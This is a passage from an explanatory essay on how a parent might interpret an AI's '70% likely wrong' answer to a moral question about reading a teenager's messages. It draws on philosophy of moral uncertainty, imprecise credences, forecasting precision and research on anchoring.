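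In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Makins (2021) gives the example of someone who is surer that it is right to save a drowning child than that they should donate most of their wealth to overseas charities. This is a difference in certitude. In another example, a person reads about the successes of non-violent protest and becomes more confident that political activism matters, so their earlier judgement was not fully robust. Makins adds that they may also come to think activism matters more than they had thought, so importance can change over time.

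"70% likely wrong" conveys only how confident the speaker is that an act is wrong. One standard proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to multiply an option's value on each moral view by one's credence in that view, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Theisen gives the example of a gynaecologist who is 70% sure that a 12-week fetus lacks the moral status that would make an abortion wrong. Theisen assigns −100 to performing the abortion if the fetus has that status, −40 to refusing the patient if it does not, and 0 to the other two outcomes.

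performing the abortion: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−100) = −30

refusing: 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 0 = −28

Refusing scores slightly better, although the gynaecologist thinks performing the abortion is probably permissible. If denying the patient's choice had a value of −50 instead of −40 and the credences stayed the same, refusing would score −35 and the recommendation would reverse.

The parent's case could work the same way. Suppose reading the messages would be a small wrong (−10) if privacy outweighs safety, and leaving the phone alone would be a serious failure to protect the child (−40) if it doesn't. With a credence of 0.7 that privacy comes first, reading scores −7 and not reading scores −12. An AI that reasoned this way could tell the parent, without contradiction, that reading the messages is 70% likely to be wrong but is still the better choice.

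Philosophers dispute this method, partly because it requires a common scale for how bad things are under rival moral views. Theisen also doubts that ordinary people think moral uncertainty should count in this way. Theisen and James Andow ran an experiment in which participants did not treat a wrongdoer's moral ignorance, the extreme case of moral uncertainty, as an excuse. Still, a parent can see without the arithmetic that a probable small wrong may matter less than an unlikely disaster.

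Robustness matters when someone challenges an AI's answer. Suppose two AIs both answer "70% likely wrong", and the parent objects that parents are responsible for what happens on a phone they pay for. One AI drops to 40%, while the other has already considered the objection and stays at 70%. The parent could not have known from the identical first answers that one AI was much more settled than the other.

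### If moral judgements are not beliefs

Smith used the three features to argue against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are something like desires rather than beliefs about facts. If judging an act wrong is a belief, certitude is the degree of belief and importance is the degree of wrongness. But a desire seems to vary only in its strength and its stability over time. Stability can account for robustness, but strength can't represent both certitude and importance. As Makins explains, a single measure of strength can't distinguish being confident that telling the truth is slightly good from being less confident that it is extremely good.

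If Smith is right, a non-cognitivist has trouble explaining what the number in "70% likely wrong" measures. One response, which Makins mentions but does not take, is to give up on moral certitude and treat the strength of a moral attitude as its importance. Of these readings, only the gravity reading would then make sense. Most non-cognitivists who have replied to Smith try to explain certitude instead.

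Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, suggests that moral certitude is confidence about what an improved version of oneself, who might be cleverer and better informed, would want. Lenman is quite sure that an improved Lenman would want the actual one to quit smoking, but has no idea whether the improved one thinks it is time to get married. Importance is how strongly the improved self would want something. On this view, a friend who told the parent "70% likely wrong" would be 70% confident that an improved version of the friend would oppose reading the messages. Ridge objects that this is too intellectual, because people can be more or less confident without forming opinions about whether their judgements would survive such improvement.

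Ridge had earlier proposed that certitude was the relative strength of a person's motivation to act on a moral judgement, but abandoned the idea after criticism from Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson. On that account, nothing would count as complete certainty, because desires have no maximum strength. The account would also imply, absurdly, that people who fall in love become less sure of all their moral views, because love would weaken their moral motives relative to their other desires.

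Other replies add structure to the attitudes themselves. In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) argues that some versions of non-cognitivism can meet Smith's challenge. Makins describes Sepielli's approach as combining an ordinary attitude, such as blame, with a second attitude of being in favour of blaming. Because the two attitudes vary in degree, they can represent both certitude and importance.

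Makins thinks ordinary desires already have enough structure, because people can be ambivalent. In Plato's *Republic*, Leontius passes corpses and badly wants to look at them, but is also disgusted and covers his eyes. Psychologists used to measure attitudes on a single line from negative to positive, which would put Leontius in the middle, along with people who don't care either way. In 1972, K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides separately, which distinguishes ambivalence from indifference. Makins argues that moral doubt can be this kind of inner conflict.

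A single percentage has the same limitation as the old scale. If the AI answers "50%", the parent can't tell whether it found strong reasons on both sides or hardly any on either.

In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, moral confidence added up more like belief than like desire, which counts against explaining moral doubt as ambivalence. They argue that philosophers such as Makins and Sepielli must now explain why a feature of desires would behave like a probability. Accounts that treat certitude as a belief about something non-moral don't have this problem.

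Ridge more recently proposed that non-cognitivists can adopt the same account of credence as everyone else. Roughly, a person's credence in a claim depends on what they would risk on it being true, counted in things they care about rather than just money. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that secret reading is wrong would stake up to 7 units to win 3. This doesn't obviously require the judgement to be a belief about a moral fact. But Ridge notes an objection from James Dreier, who thought that neither non-cognitivists nor their opponents could really explain what winning a bet on a fundamental moral claim would mean.

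The replies differ on what moral confidence is, but they all separate it from how bad the act is, so the parent doesn't have to settle this debate. Unless the parent is willing to give up the idea of moral doubt altogether, they would be wrong to take "70% likely wrong" as a measure of how bad the act is.

### Do people think of moral beliefs in percentages?

A number may also seem out of place in a moral answer. In *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo asked 279 American undergraduates whether they agreed with 20 claims, five each about politics, religion, morality and science. The moral claims included "Paying for sex is always immoral" and "Killing a person can never be justified". For each claim, the students then chose the better description of their belief: that the claim (or its opposite, if they had disagreed) was simply true, or that it was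 true with some probability between 50 and 100%.

The instructions explained that the question was not about confidence. Two people might both put the chance that nuclear power is safe at 80% if pressed for a number, but only one of them may naturally think of its safety as a matter of probability. The researchers call that person's belief probabilistic and the other's binary.

On average, students described 8.7 of their 20 beliefs as probabilistic. The published figures for each claim work out as follows.

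| Subject | Share of beliefs described as probabilistic |
|---|---|
| Science | 63% |
| Morality | 41% |
| Politics | 37% |
| Religion | 34% |

Students were more likely to choose the binary description for beliefs they were surer of. After adjusting for how sure they were, the difference between science and each of the other three subjects was still statistically significant, but the differences among those three were not. Students also chose the binary description more often for claims about what is good or what should happen than for claims about how things are. The more students thought it was morally good to believe a claim, the more likely they were to treat it as binary.

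Students described some moral beliefs as probabilistic more often than others. Only 27% of those who thought that paying for sex is always immoral described their belief this way, compared with 58% of those who disagreed. About half of those who thought it could be acceptable to steal medication that one can't afford described their belief as probabilistic. Percentages therefore have some place in moral thinking, but students preferred to state most of the moral beliefs in the study without them.

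Nelson and colleagues also tested whether people are more intellectually humble, or aware of their own ignorance and fallibility, about beliefs they treat as probabilistic. They expected a link because such beliefs leave open the possibility of being wrong. Students who scored higher on general measures of humility did not describe more of their beliefs as probabilistic.

The researchers then recruited two samples of American adults, each nationally representative in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. One sample of 269 people considered the five political claims, and the other, of 270, considered the five moral ones. This time, participants also rated their humility about each belief, for example by saying whether their view on an issue was just as likely to be wrong as other views.

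With these ratings, participants did show more humility about the beliefs they described as probabilistic, even after the researchers controlled for how likely participants thought each claim was to be true. A one-standard-deviation increase in humility multiplied the odds of a probabilistic description by about 2.5 for moral beliefs and roughly doubled them for political beliefs.

These results are correlational. Thinking in probabilities might make people humbler, humility might lead them to think in probabilities, or something else, such as knowing that an issue is controversial, might cause both. The participants were also describing their own beliefs rather than interpreting an adviser's. The study did not test whether "70% likely wrong" makes an AI seem humble or makes the parent more open-minded. It gives somewhat better support to the guess that a parent who thinks of right and wrong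 in binary terms may be puzzled by a moral percentage and read it as a measure of something more familiar, such as public opinion or the seriousness of the act.

Theisen's research suggests another possibility. In the first of the two studies on what people think moral uncertainty is about, the most common answer was ambivalence. The relativist answers became the majority only after Theisen rewrote the options to distinguish them more sharply. When asked the point of resolving moral uncertainty, people most often said it was to learn about themselves and their own views. Most would do this by introspecting or asking an expert. In the first study, people who believed in objective moral facts were more likely than others to consult science or philosophy.

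A parent who thinks of moral uncertainty in this way might take "70% likely wrong" to mean a 70% chance that they themselves would condemn the act if they thought it through. An AI that has only read one short question about a teenager's phone knows very little about the parent's values, so it has almost no basis for such a prediction. But the parent couldn't tell from the percentage that the AI wasn't making that prediction.

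## Is a percentage on a moral question more precise than it can be?

A parent who correctly reads "70% likely wrong" as the AI's own degree of confidence may still doubt that anyone could know such a thing so exactly. This is an objection to false precision, which means stating a quantity more finely than its basis supports. Intelligence analysts have heard it for decades. In a leading textbook, Mark Lowenthal asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction, and answered that the analyst is relying on gut feeling in either case. Friedman, Baker and colleagues quote this objection in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) and test it on forecasts of world events.

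The complaint that a percentage is too precise can mean that the speaker has no opinion as precise as the number. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr, 2019) describes the view that people typically have no state of mind that distinguishes a credence of 0.8 from one of 0.8000000000000001. The same could be true of much bigger differences. If a language model's answer varies between 60% and 80% when someone repeats the question, it is hard to say that the model has a credence of exactly 70%.

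A percentage can also be too precise because the speaker has a definite opinion but too little evidence to base it on. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. A bystander with unlimited computing power could settle on a 54% chance that the next object will be toothpaste, but the evidence doesn't seem to favour 54% over 18% or 91%.

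When a model's answers vary, averaging many of them would give a more stable percentage, but it would not make up for limited evidence, such as the AI's lack of any record of past moral cases.

### Credences without a single number

Some philosophers think that thin evidence calls for an imprecise credence, which is a set or interval of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares having an imprecise credence to being a committee whose members each have an exact one. Suppose the credences on an AI's committee range from 0.6 to 0.8 on whether secret reading is wrong. The members all think it is more likely wrong than not, so the AI thinks so too. They disagree about whether it is at least 70% likely to be wrong, so the AI has no settled view on that.

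Exact numbers can also produce an interval. In the earlier formula, credences of *v* = 0.5 that privacy outweighs safety and *d* = 0.4 that there is no danger for the messages to reveal gave 0.7, but only because the formula treated the two as independent. They may not be. An AI with a trusting picture of teenagers might lean towards both. If the AI doesn't know how they are related, all it can say is that

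max(*v*, *d*) ≤ credence that the act is wrong ≤ min(*v* + *d*, 1)

which gives anything from 0.5 to 0.9. An AI that reports 70% has made an assumption that the parent can't see.

The main argument for imprecise credences is that a single number can't show both how strongly the evidence favors a claim and how much evidence there is. A credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads could rest on a hundred tosses or on no information about the coin. An imprecise credence can be 0.5 for the well-tested coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the unknown one.

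Defenders of exact credences reply that the two opinions differ in robustness, since one more toss would change the opinion about the unknown coin much more. The width of an interval is also an unreliable guide to the amount of evidence, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other provide plenty of evidence but still leave a wide interval.

Another argument is that people should be able to suspend judgement. Someone with an exact credence must regard at least one side of any bet as acceptable, however little they know. The philosopher Mark Kaplan points out that a person who says "0.8" because they have to name a figure may have no reason for choosing that number. He accuses those who demand such figures of "advocating false precision".

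Carr objects that the ends of an interval are just as arbitrary as a single number. If the evidence is too vague to support exactly 0.7, it can hardly support an interval from 0.6 to 0.8 over one from 0.6 to 0.80001. Carr proposes keeping exact credences and being uncertain about which one the evidence supports. An AI taking this approach might say, "My figure is 70%, but I'm not sure it's the right one."

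Elga's objection concerns decisions. Someone offers two bets on the same claim, one straight after the other.

| Bet | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Anyone who follows an exact credence would take at least one, because bet A is worth taking if the credence is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4. But a person whose credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8 could apparently treat each bet as optional and turn both down. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have exact credences.

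Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Other philosophers found a decision rule for imprecise credences that forbids refusing both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged this. Bradley and Steele, however, think the rule gives odd advice in other cases.

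Imprecise credences can also stay the same when new evidence arrives. Suppose an AI's credence that privacy outweighs safety covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A good argument for privacy would raise almost every credence in that range, but the raised credences would still fill the whole range, so the AI's overall view would not change. Some philosophers conclude that nobody should start from so wide a range.

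In a puzzle by Roger White, evidence seems to make a person's credence less precise. In a version adapted to the parent's case, someone who knows whether secret reading is wrong labels one side of a fair coin "wrong" and the other "not wrong", putting the true answer on heads and hiding which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with "wrong" facing up, so it landed heads if and only if secret reading is wrong. Before the toss, a person whose credence that secret reading is wrong ranges from 0 to 1 had a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads. After seeing "wrong", their credence in heads also ranges from 0 to 1. Seeing "not wrong" would have had the same effect.

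These problems matter more for a theory of ideal reasoning than for a parent reading a chatbot's answer. Carr and the philosophers Carr criticizes disagree about whether this kind of uncertainty belongs in the credence itself or in a separate opinion about which credence is right. On either view, an answer that says only "70% likely wrong" leaves this uncertainty out.

### What rounding costs forecasters

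Research on forecasting shows that a number based on judgement can contain useful detail. Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave percentages on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The agency did not try to pick questions that suited statistical models.

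The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for these questions is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. The researchers then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the range that a word or label would cover and recalculated the scores. With three confidence levels, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%.

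They tried the seven likelihood terms that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use, three confidence levels, and phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a claim is more likely true than false. The table gives the average increase in error.

| Forecasters | Seven terms | Three levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
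| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The figures for superforecasters are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with, and partly because some questions raised the average. The superforecasters' median increases were 1.7%, 54.7% and 141.7%.

Rounding made even the untrained forecasters less accurate, which is strong evidence against the view that numbers from gut feeling contain only arbitrary detail. But it doesn't justify every digit. In a deliberately cautious test, the researchers looked for the smallest number of equal categories into which forecasts could be rounded without reliably losing accuracy. The average was about 6 across questions and 11 across superforecasters, or categories about 16 and 9 percentage points wide. By that standard, Lowenthal's two chances are about as close as a superforecaster could reliably tell apart.

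The forecasters seem to have sensed this. They could have used any whole percentage, but about half of their forecasts were multiples of 10 and another quarter were other multiples of 5. A parent who takes the AI's "70%" as a similarly round figure will not think the AI has ruled out 68%.

Precision also mattered less around 70% than near the ends of the scale. When the researchers divided the scale into seven equal parts, rounding increased superforecasters' error by an average of 7% for estimates between 57% and 71%, and by 86% for estimates below 14% or above 86%.

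All the volunteers answered in percentages, so the study did not compare numbers with the words people would have chosen themselves. It also assumed an ideal reader, who would take each term to mean the midpoint of its official range. For that reader, using seven terms reduced accuracy by less than 1% on average, so most of the harm from using a reasonably rich set of words must come from people misreading them.

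The Brier score can measure how much accuracy a reader loses by misreading a forecast. If events that forecasters call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, those forecasts have an average score of 0.21. A reader who took the 70% as 65% would score 0.2125, about 1% worse, and one who took it as 55% would score 0.2325, about 11% worse.

The tournament could measure the error from rounding because its questions were clear enough for judges to record what happened. A moral verdict has no such outcome to check against, so we can't measure whether rounding makes it less accurate. The study does undermine one argument against moral percentages, that a number must be meaningless if it comes from judgement rather than a formula, but it doesn't show that an AI's 70% on a moral question is more informative than "probably".

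There is some reason to doubt that precise percentages help on moral questions as they do in forecasting. Precision was most useful to forecasters who were already accurate, had answered many questions and had trained in probabilistic reasoning. Forecasters can also learn from past forecasts whether they should have said 60% when they said 70%, which an AI can't do with its moral verdicts.

Researchers could, in principle, test an AI's forecasts on the factual parts of the parent's question, for instance by finding out how often children discover that a parent has read their messages. On the question of values, they could check only whether the AI is consistent, such as whether it gives similar figures when they reword the question, and a consistent AI could still be wrong every time.

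### Shared outrage, scattered dollars

Finer numbers can also do worse than coarse ones. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) found this for punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish a wrongdoer. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) gives a fuller account for lawyers.

Researchers recruited 899 people in Texas who were eligible for jury service and gave each person ten short cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury. On a scale from 0 to 6, one group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely it should be punished. A third group decided how many dollars the company should pay.

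The researchers imitated juries by drawing sets of 12 answers at random and treating the median of each set as the verdict. They did this for 28 versions of the cases, repeated the process with new juries and calculated the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the second set of juries reproduced the pattern of the first perfectly.

| What the juries decided | Typical correlation between two sets of juries |
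|---|---|
| How outrageous the behaviour was | 0.87 |
| How severely to punish it | 0.89 |
| How many dollars to award | 0.42 |

In the case with the highest punishment ratings, the simulated awards ranged from about $500,000 to $15 million, even after the researchers excluded the most extreme 5%. People of different sexes, incomes and ethnic groups ranked the cases almost identically by how much punishment each deserved.

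The researchers attribute this to dollars having no upper limit and jurors having no reference point for a moderate award. One person might choose 200 where another chooses 10. If a second case seems two and a half times as bad to both, they will choose 500 and 25, so they agree about how the cases compare but not about the amounts. A scale from 0 to 6 prevents much of this disagreement because both ends have a description.

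The coarse ratings predicted the whole sample's median dollar award better than the juries' own dollar figures did. The researchers converted the punishment ratings into dollars with a formula based on the whole sample. In the typical case, the juries' own figures were off by more than twice as much as the converted ratings.

Exxon funded the study, and large companies have an interest in showing that juries' awards are erratic. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* describes later experiments with more than 600 mock juries. These juries also tended to agree in their moral judgements but make unpredictable awards.

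A percentage is more like a 0-to-6 rating than a dollar amount. It has a limit at each end, and both limits have a clear meaning. The values in between can also be given a clear meaning, since a 70% chance is the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red. Two advisers with the same doubts about secret reading might say 60% and 80%, but if both thought it more likely wrong than not, their answers couldn't differ by a factor of 20. The study is therefore weak evidence against percentages and no evidence against numbers in general, because the ratings people agreed on were numbers.

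But limits may not remove the whole problem. The participants agreed about how bad the companies' behaviour was, but they might not agree about how likely an act is to be wrong. They also agreed more closely about the order of the cases than about the exact ratings. An urn also doesn't much help someone who can't tell whether their doubt about privacy is more like 60 red balls or 80. So two AIs could weigh the same reasons in the same way and still report different percentages.

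Participants who had seen only one case tended to place it towards the middle of the 0-to-6 scale, and they distinguished the cases better once they had others for comparison. A parent usually asks about one act, so an AI that behaved like these participants would give percentages too close to the middle. The study can't show whether AIs do this on moral questions.

### A parent with a 60% threshold

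Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. In their written report to President Kennedy, they described this only as "a fair chance". Friedman and colleagues recount that the report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. That misunderstanding mattered much more than whether the chiefs could have justified 30% over 25% or 35%.

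The parent's case can work in the same way. Suppose the parent will leave the phone alone if the chance that reading the messages is wrong exceeds 60%. This threshold would make sense if reading had a value of −10 when it is wrong and +15 when it isn't, compared with 0 for leaving the phone alone. These are the stakes of Elga's bet A, and if *p* is the chance that reading is wrong,

expected value of reading = 15 − 25*p*

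which is zero when *p* = 0.6.

Suppose the AI says "70% likely wrong", although 65% or 75% would be equally defensible. The parent would leave the phone alone at any of the three figures, so the false precision doesn't change the decision. If the AI instead says "probably wrong" and the parent takes this to mean 55%, they will read the messages, which has an expected value of −2.5 at the AI's credence of 70%.

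Only some parents would misread the word in this direction. If their readings of "probably" followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the Leeds students' readings, about one in seven would be below 0.6 using the students' figures for criticisms and impositions, and nearly four in ten using their figures for neutral statements. So "probably wrong" might lead a small or large minority of parents to read the messages, while "70%" would not lead any parent who understood and trusted it to do so.

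Other thresholds give different results.

| Parent leaves the phone alone above | Would 65 or 75% have changed the choice made at 70%? | Would hearing 55% have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | No |
| 60% | No | Yes |
| 68% | Yes, 65% would have | Yes |
| 72% | Yes, 75% would have | No |
| 80% | No | No |

An error matters only if the parent's threshold lies between the figure they should have had and the figure they acted on. If parents' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a 5-point error would change the choice of 5% of them, and a 15-point error 15%. The larger error also does more harm on average to the parents it affects, because some of them end up further on the wrong side of their threshold. If the stakes are the same for everyone, total harm increases with the square of the error, so the 15-point misreading does nine times as much harm as the 5-point false precision.

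The harm from false precision is harder to see when the stated percentage is close to the threshold. A parent with a threshold of 68% would leave the phone alone if told 70%, without knowing that 65% was equally defensible and would have led them to read the messages. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, but a parent who knew the answer was so unsettled might talk to the child first instead of acting on a two-point difference. Stating a range would at least show that the answer could fall on either side of the threshold.

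The comparison also depends on the assumption that only figures between 65 and 75% are defensible. If the AI doesn't know how its doubts about values and facts are related, the defensible range in the earlier example is 50 to 90%, which includes the parent's 60% threshold. Reporting 70% could then be off by up to 20 points, about the same as the typical error estimated earlier for "probably wrong". Using that phrase instead would not help much, because the AI would choose it under the same uncertainty, and parents' different readings of it would add a second error.

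Extra precision matters most when one mistake would be far worse than the other. Suppose an act would do 20 times as much harm if it is wrong as it would do good if it isn't. Going ahead is then justified only if the chance that the act is wrong is below 1/21, or just under 5%. An AI that put that chance at 2% would support going ahead, and one that put it at 10% would not, but either might say "very unlikely to be wrong". Superforecasters gained most from precision at this end of the scale. But for the tournament's forecasters as a whole, rounding such extreme estimates slightly improved the median score, and nobody knows which group an AI would resemble on moral questions.

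## Does a stated number shift the asker's own moral judgement?

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Their estimates moved towards the number on the wheel, even though it was unrelated to the question. Englich (2006) uses the experiment in *Blind or Biased?* to introduce anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their later estimates towards it.

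A parent who reads "70% likely wrong" may understand the figure, regard it as a rough guess, and still move their own estimate too close to 70%, an effect called anchoring. "Probably wrong" gives them no number to anchor on, so a percentage could mislead more than a word, even for a parent who interprets both correctly.

### Why a number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor and move away from it only until they reach a value that seems acceptable. Suppose a parent would accept any figure between 35 and 55%. After hearing 70%, they would come down only to 55%, and after hearing 20%, they would go up only to 35%.

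Englich points out that insufficient adjustment can't explain why plausible anchors have an effect, since someone who already finds 70% acceptable has no reason to adjust. The model also implies that people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, could not confirm this prediction in four studies with 898 participants.

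Another explanation is that an anchor affects which reasons come to mind. To decide whether the answer is above or below 70%, people consider whether it could be 70% and search their memory for things that fit. Those things are then the easiest to recall when people make their own estimate. A parent who hears "70% likely wrong" might remember how it felt when their own mother opened their letters. If the same parent heard "20% likely wrong", they might remember a news story about a stranger who contacted a child online.

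On the first account, the parent only picks a poor number, while on the second, the number changes what they think about, which matters more for a moral decision. A third theory holds that anchors distort only how people use the answer scale, so the parent might say "60%" instead of "50%" without feeling any differently about the phone. This distortion should disappear once people consider another number on the same scale. In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021), participants compared each of 13 objects with its own random number, all on one scale, before estimating anything, and each number still influenced the estimate for its object.

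Anchoring replicates well, but its strength varies a lot. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results. Answers given after high and low anchors differed by an average of 0.825 standard deviations, a large effect that remained large after corrections for unpublished null results. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random or people saw it only incidentally, and interventions to reduce the bias also weakened it. An earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, in which knowledge of the subject also affected the strength of anchoring.

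Prices may be a closer parallel to moral questions than facts about the United Nations, because there is no correct answer to how much a box of chocolates should be worth to someone. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept for things. The early studies found strong anchoring, but later ones found weaker and less consistent effects.

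### Judges who rolled dice

Anchors also affect people whose job is to decide what a wrongdoer deserves. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals read detailed case files, saw a number that should have been irrelevant, and then passed sentence. In one case, a woman had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time.

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) list the effect sizes in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*. Each is the difference between the average sentences in the high and low groups, in standard deviations.

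| Where the number came from | Low and high anchors | Participants | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist's question | 1 or 3 years | 42 | 0.83 |
| A prosecutor's demand, described as random | 3 or 9 months | 39 | 0.71 |
| A prosecutor's demand, chosen by dice | 3 or 9 months | 52 | 0.80 |

The participants in the second study were judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. In the third, junior lawyers rolled the dice themselves, which the researchers had secretly loaded, and wrote the result on their questionnaires. Afterwards, 79% said the number was irrelevant to their decision.

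A fourth study tested the explanation based on recall. After rolling the dice but before passing sentence, participants sorted words as incriminating or exculpatory as fast as they could. Those who had rolled the high number sorted the incriminating words faster, which suggests that they were already thinking of reasons for a harsh sentence.

These samples are small, but Bystranowski and colleagues found the same pattern across 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The average effect size was 0.91 between high and low anchors, and 0.58 between an anchor and none. Correcting for studies that had probably gone unpublished reduced these to 0.62 and 0.40. Scales with fixed limits did not consistently weaken the effect, so the 0 and 100 limits on percentages probably don't protect the parent from anchoring.

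Some of the anchors were clearly irrelevant. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes judges who had to fine a business called "Roadhouse 11,866", seven of whom set the fine at $11,866.

An experiment by Englich and Rost is more worrying for moral advice, which usually comes with reasons. Participants read a prosecutor's high or low sentencing demand and strong or weak arguments for the defence. They could tell which arguments were strong, but the prosecutor's number affected their sentences and the quality of the arguments did not. A parent who reacted the same way would understand the AI's explanation and still be influenced mainly by the 70%.

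However, a judge has to produce a number of months, and a number just seen is an obvious place to start, whereas the parent has to decide whether to pick up the phone. These studies don't show that an anchor of 70% would change that decision, even if it changed the percentage the parent would give a researcher.

### More or less than 75% appropriate?

The closest test with moral questions is a master's thesis from Ankara, *Anchored Moral Values* (Akkaya, 2024). Akkaya gave 253 people four dilemmas about doing harm for a greater good, such as causing a wounded soldier's death so that he can't reveal secrets under torture. One group said whether the act was more or less than 75% morally appropriate, a second group did the same with 25%, and a third saw no number. All three groups then rated the act's appropriateness as a percentage.

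| Number in the question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 75% | 68.0% |
| None | 58.3% |
| 25% | 53.0% |

The high anchor raised ratings by about 10 points. The low anchor seemed to lower them by 5 points, but that difference was not statistically significant. The two anchored groups differed by about 0.74 standard deviations, which is close to the effects in the dice studies. People who said that being moral was central to their identity gave ratings similar to everyone else's, and the anchors did not affect them significantly less.

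The anchors were 50 points apart and the ratings 15 points apart, so about 30% of the difference between the anchors carried over to the ratings. If parents reacted to an AI's confidence in the same way, an AI that said 80% instead of an equally defensible 60% would raise their own figure by about 6 points. False precision could therefore influence parents' own opinions as well as their estimates of the AI's opinion.

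But Akkaya's participants rated how appropriate an act was, not how likely it was to be wrong. The 75% also didn't represent anyone's opinion. Some participants may still have treated it as a hint, assuming that a researcher wouldn't ask about 75% without a reason.

*The Effect of Probability Anchors on Moral Decision Making* (Brand and Oaksford, 2015) is less relevant than its title suggests. Brand and Oaksford asked 225 people to rate acts on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory". In one dilemma, a hospital attendant can divert poisonous fumes from a room with five patients to a room with one. Participants learned that after ten minutes there was a 50% chance that a lethal amount had reached the five, and then that five, ten or fifteen minutes had passed.

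These odds strongly affected how permissible people found the acts. The partial eta squared was 0.40, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the odds explain all the variation not due to other factors. In a second experiment, 70 people also saw the odds of success as a percentage, and the partial eta squared was 0.23.

There were two exceptions. In the first experiment, the odds made no difference to judgements about the trolley problem, possibly because people didn't believe that a longer signal wire would make a rescue less likely to work, but they did make a difference once participants saw explicit percentages. The odds also had little effect on judgements about whether a doctor may kill a healthy person for their organs, since most people already considered this forbidden. A parent who thinks snooping is unforgivable would likewise change their judgement little.

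Brand and Oaksford call the 50% figure an anchor, but they kept it fixed and varied the chance that the act would succeed. It makes sense to be less willing to sacrifice one patient if the other five will probably die anyway. The results show that people take stated odds into account in moral judgements, including about acts they tend to judge by rules rather than consequences. They don't show that an arbitrary number biases those judgements, and Brand and Oaksford note that the effect of changing the anchor had not yet been studied.

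### "Will die" and "100% chance of one death"

Moral choices can also depend on whether a description uses words or numbers. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020), 272 people chose whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. One group read what "will" happen under each option, and the other read that each outcome had a "100% chance" of happening.

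| Dilemma | Chose the sacrifice, "will" | Chose the sacrifice, "100%" |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a train to another track | 78% | 82% |
| Push a man off a footbridge | 36% | 43% |
| Burning building | 53% | 67% |
| Lifeboat | 71% | 81% |

In all seven dilemmas for which the paper gives percentages, people were less willing to kill in the "will" version, by an average of 9 points. Shou and colleagues think people don't take "will" to mean certainty. In their first study, 84 people read dilemmas that said what "will" happen, and only about 14% of their responses rated the sacrifice as completely certain to save the others.

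Another difference is that "The individual will die" mentions a person, while "100% chance of one death" sounds like a statistic, which may have made the sacrifice easier to accept. Whichever explanation is right, two phrases that the researchers intended to mean the same thing led to different moral choices.

The study varied the probability of outcomes, not the probability that an act is wrong. It is closer to an AI choosing whether to tell the parent that the child "will" find out or has a "100% chance" of finding out than to an AI choosing between "probably wrong" and "70% likely wrong". It also doesn't demonstrate anchoring, because the difference could come entirely from people reading "will" as less than 100%.

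### How much should the parent move?

A prosecutor's demand chosen by dice carries no information, so any movement towards it is a mistake. An AI's 70% might carry some, and a parent who ignored good advice would also be making a mistake. To measure how far people move, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final opinion − initial opinion) / (advice − initial opinion)

Suppose the parent initially thinks there is a 40% chance that reading the messages is wrong, hears the AI say 70%, and ends up at 52%. The weight is

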